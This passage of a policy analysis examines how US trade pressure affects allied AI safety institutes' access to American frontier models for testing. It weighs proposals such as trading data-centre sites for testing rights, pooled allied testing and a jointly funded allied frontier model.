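The wider dispute remained unresolved in the autumn of 2026. Kirkwood wrote that talks had restarted in February but were stuck on the digital services tax and online safety rules (*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, 2026). Trump had threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes. In August Britain said it was willing to discuss the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). Kirkwood cites a Politico report that Britain would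 replace it only once there was a "global solution". In September an American trade envoy still accused London of choosing "Brussels over America" (Euronews, *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'*, 2026).

Cooperation with the US on defence AI did not prevent a delay in UK AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reports that on 22 September the two governments were about to announce an agreement on AI for defence. UK AISI was then still waiting for the model because of the White House's request. There is no evidence that the request was connected with the tax or with trade.

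Japan's deal ran more smoothly. In March 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) reported work under the deal on medicine supply chains. Yet Japan received Mythos only in June, and then for repairing software. Even when a deal with Washington is working, it evidently does not include early access for testers unless someone negotiates that separately.

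### Tariffs and the AI Act

American pressure on the EU has been more open, but it has mostly concerned other laws. In July 2026 members of Congress asked Trump to use Section 301, a trade law that allows retaliatory tariffs, to investigate the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large online platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump announced a Section 301 investigation that month and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies through fines (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

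In October the US renewed a warning that it would not lower its tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a Politico report quoted in Penfrat (2026). The European Commission had passed this message to the member states.

The AI Act also has American critics. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter investment and weaken the United States against China. She wants Europe to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington. But this is a think tank's argument, and the steel warning, as Politico reported it, did not mention the AI Act.

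No public evidence shows that trade pressure changed how the AI Office enforces the Act. The office sent its first requests for information a month after Trump announced his investigation, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further in October and November. It probably would not have done this if it had decided to leave American companies alone. But by early December it had only asked questions. Fear of tariffs could explain that restraint, but so could the office's small staff, its slow procedures and the fact that its powers are new.

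The Commission's next decisions should be more informative. If it found OpenAI's answers inadequate and still did nothing, it would have to explain why. If Mistral, a French developer, had a similar failure, outsiders could also compare how the Commission treated the two companies.

Pressure can also make a government less willing to give way. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) writes that the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland early that year was a turning point for European officials and hardened attitudes to American technology. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reported open resistance to Washington's demands in August.

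### Acting on AI risk against American wishes

Allied governments have taken positions on AI risk that the White House rejected. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Australia signed, as did Canada (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). The next day, Trump told the United Nations that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

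Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not back down, telling reporters, "We have put forward a strong position" (AAP News, *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*). There is no report of Washington punishing Australia or Canada for signing, but many others signed too, and the statement did not require any American developer to do anything. Australia and Canada also had some support from American industry. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the United Nations to ask for oversight themselves.

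Britain tried to disagree more quietly. Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's coming G20 presidency to seek a global AI agreement, and argued Britain could be an "honest broker", partly because of UK AISI's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also promised to look for "common ground" with Trump (ABC News, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN*). They still disagreed about AI regulation when they met on 22 September (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Trump Hails Burnham as 'Natural Businessperson' and Says UK Is 'More Up'*). The disagreement did not prevent a settlement, as the White House had reportedly let British testing resume within three weeks.

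Brokering the negotiations would give Burnham a reason to protect UK AISI's independence, because he would need other countries to trust its findings. But he would also need Trump to take part, and a damaging UK AISI report about an American model during the talks would be inconvenient.

The EU has gone further than either country, because its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic had legal force. It sent them while Washington was investigating how the EU treated other American companies. Washington is not known to have taken any measure in response to those questions specifically. Canada summoned OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but this is a weaker example because nothing suggests that Washington objected.

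In all these cases, politicians disagreed with Washington about rules. There seems to be no public case in which an allied institute reported a measurement or a danger, the US government rejected it, and the institute had to defend it. UK AISI's October report on Mythos 5 comes closest because it criticised an American model soon after a dispute over access. However, no American official is known to have contested the report.

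### Proposals for more bargaining power

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, describes four strategies for countries without leading AI companies. These countries can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with each other, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Three more specific proposals would affect testing.

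| Proposal | Likely cost | Possible gain for an institute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in return for access | Land, electricity and faster permits; companies pay for most construction | A contractual right to test | A US export ban would override it |
| Pooled allied testing | No published estimate; probably tens of millions of pounds a year | One negotiating position, more staff | One American request could cut off every member |
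| An allied frontier model | About $500 billion over four years | Full access to at least one leading model | Needs American chips; no clear way to earn the money back |

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours the first. He argues in *Import Imperatives* that most countries should buy access to the best models under agreements between governments and developers, rather than rely on ordinary subscriptions. He warns that a supplier may raise its prices, ration its computing power when demand is high, or cut a country off.

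Each danger needs a different remedy. A country can resist high prices by making it easy to switch between suppliers. It can guard against rationing by contracting with several suppliers and building enough data centres at home to run the models it uses. Nothing fully protects it from a cut-off, but it can run its most sensitive applications in secure domestic data centres and keep a less advanced allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback. Leicht wrote that much of the British technology deal pointed in the right direction and regretted that it had stalled.

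These agreements cover the use of models, so an institute would need its own clause. Canada could, for example, offer Heron's developer a site, electricity and quick permits for a large data centre in exchange for a promise to give Canada's institute 20 working days with every new model before release. If the White House then asked the company to withhold Heron from Canada, the company could reply that it was bound by a contract. A formal export ban would still override that contract, even if Heron were running on a computer in Alberta.

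The bargain also depends on the data centre being built. Companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the British deal, mostly for AI infrastructure, but Kirkwood wrote that some had since abandoned their pledges and that the public largely opposed the construction. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a planned supercomputer at Loughton, near London, amid grid connection delays that threatened the project (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026)). If Britain had traded a site like that for early access, it might have lost the access too. A host country would do better to secure the testing clause before it grants the permits, while the company still needs its approval.

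Pooled testing would be far cheaper. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists testing among the things middle powers could share, but gives no plan or cost estimate. Japan gave its institute about £44 million in supplementary funding in fiscal 2025, which gives a rough idea of what a serious team might cost. Britain and the EU already have most of the people needed. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the EU similar to the one Britain has with the United States. Joint testing would fit into such an agreement.

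A pool could offer a developer one set of security rules and one timetable, and its members could agree to refuse access on terms that excluded any of them. That promise would be hard to keep because UK AISI has better access than the others and would have to risk it on their behalf. A developer might also share less with five governments than with one, because a leak in any of them could expose its model. And if all five relied on a single testing team, nobody else would be in a position to notice its mistakes. It would be safer to negotiate for access together and have two teams run separate tests.

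The most ambitious proposal is to build a rival to the American models. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. He thought that Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford $500 billion between them, but that no treasury would currently agree to fund the project because nobody knows who would buy the model.

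His estimate, which comes to $125 billion a year, may even be low. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. That sum pays for much more than training one model, but it also shows how quickly the spending needed to keep up is rising.

The allies would still depend on the United States at the start. Leicht estimated that they would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, roughly a hundred times as many as Japan's Noetra project plans to use for its robotics models, although the chips are from different generations. They would also want American coding agents to speed up the work. The US government could block access to both, or retaliate with tariffs and cuts to intelligence sharing. Leicht doubted that officials who had restricted Fable 5 over its hacking capabilities would export chips so that Europe could build its own version. He concluded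 that the project probably wouldn't happen, but that a country had no other way to be certain of access to the best AI.

Emmanuel Macron made a similar proposal at the United Nations in September, asking countries to pool money and computing power for an open-source frontier model (iNews24, a South Korean news site). Brookings favors concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have stronger industries. Even that would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

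Leicht and Brookings also disagree about how to use the advantages these countries already have. American AI depends on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and Japanese materials. Leicht wants allies to use these bottlenecks aggressively in negotiations, while Brookings warns that using them as weapons would provoke the confrontation that allies want to avoid. The risk of a reaction is real. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain group that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. Under the draft, governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, and it is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover an independent project by allies.

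An allied model would solve only part of an institute's problem. The institute's testers could examine the model's parameters, compare it with Chinese models and publish without an American company's permission. But they would still need access to Heron to find out what it could do. They would also have a new conflict of interest, because their own governments would have spent $500 billion on the model they were judging.
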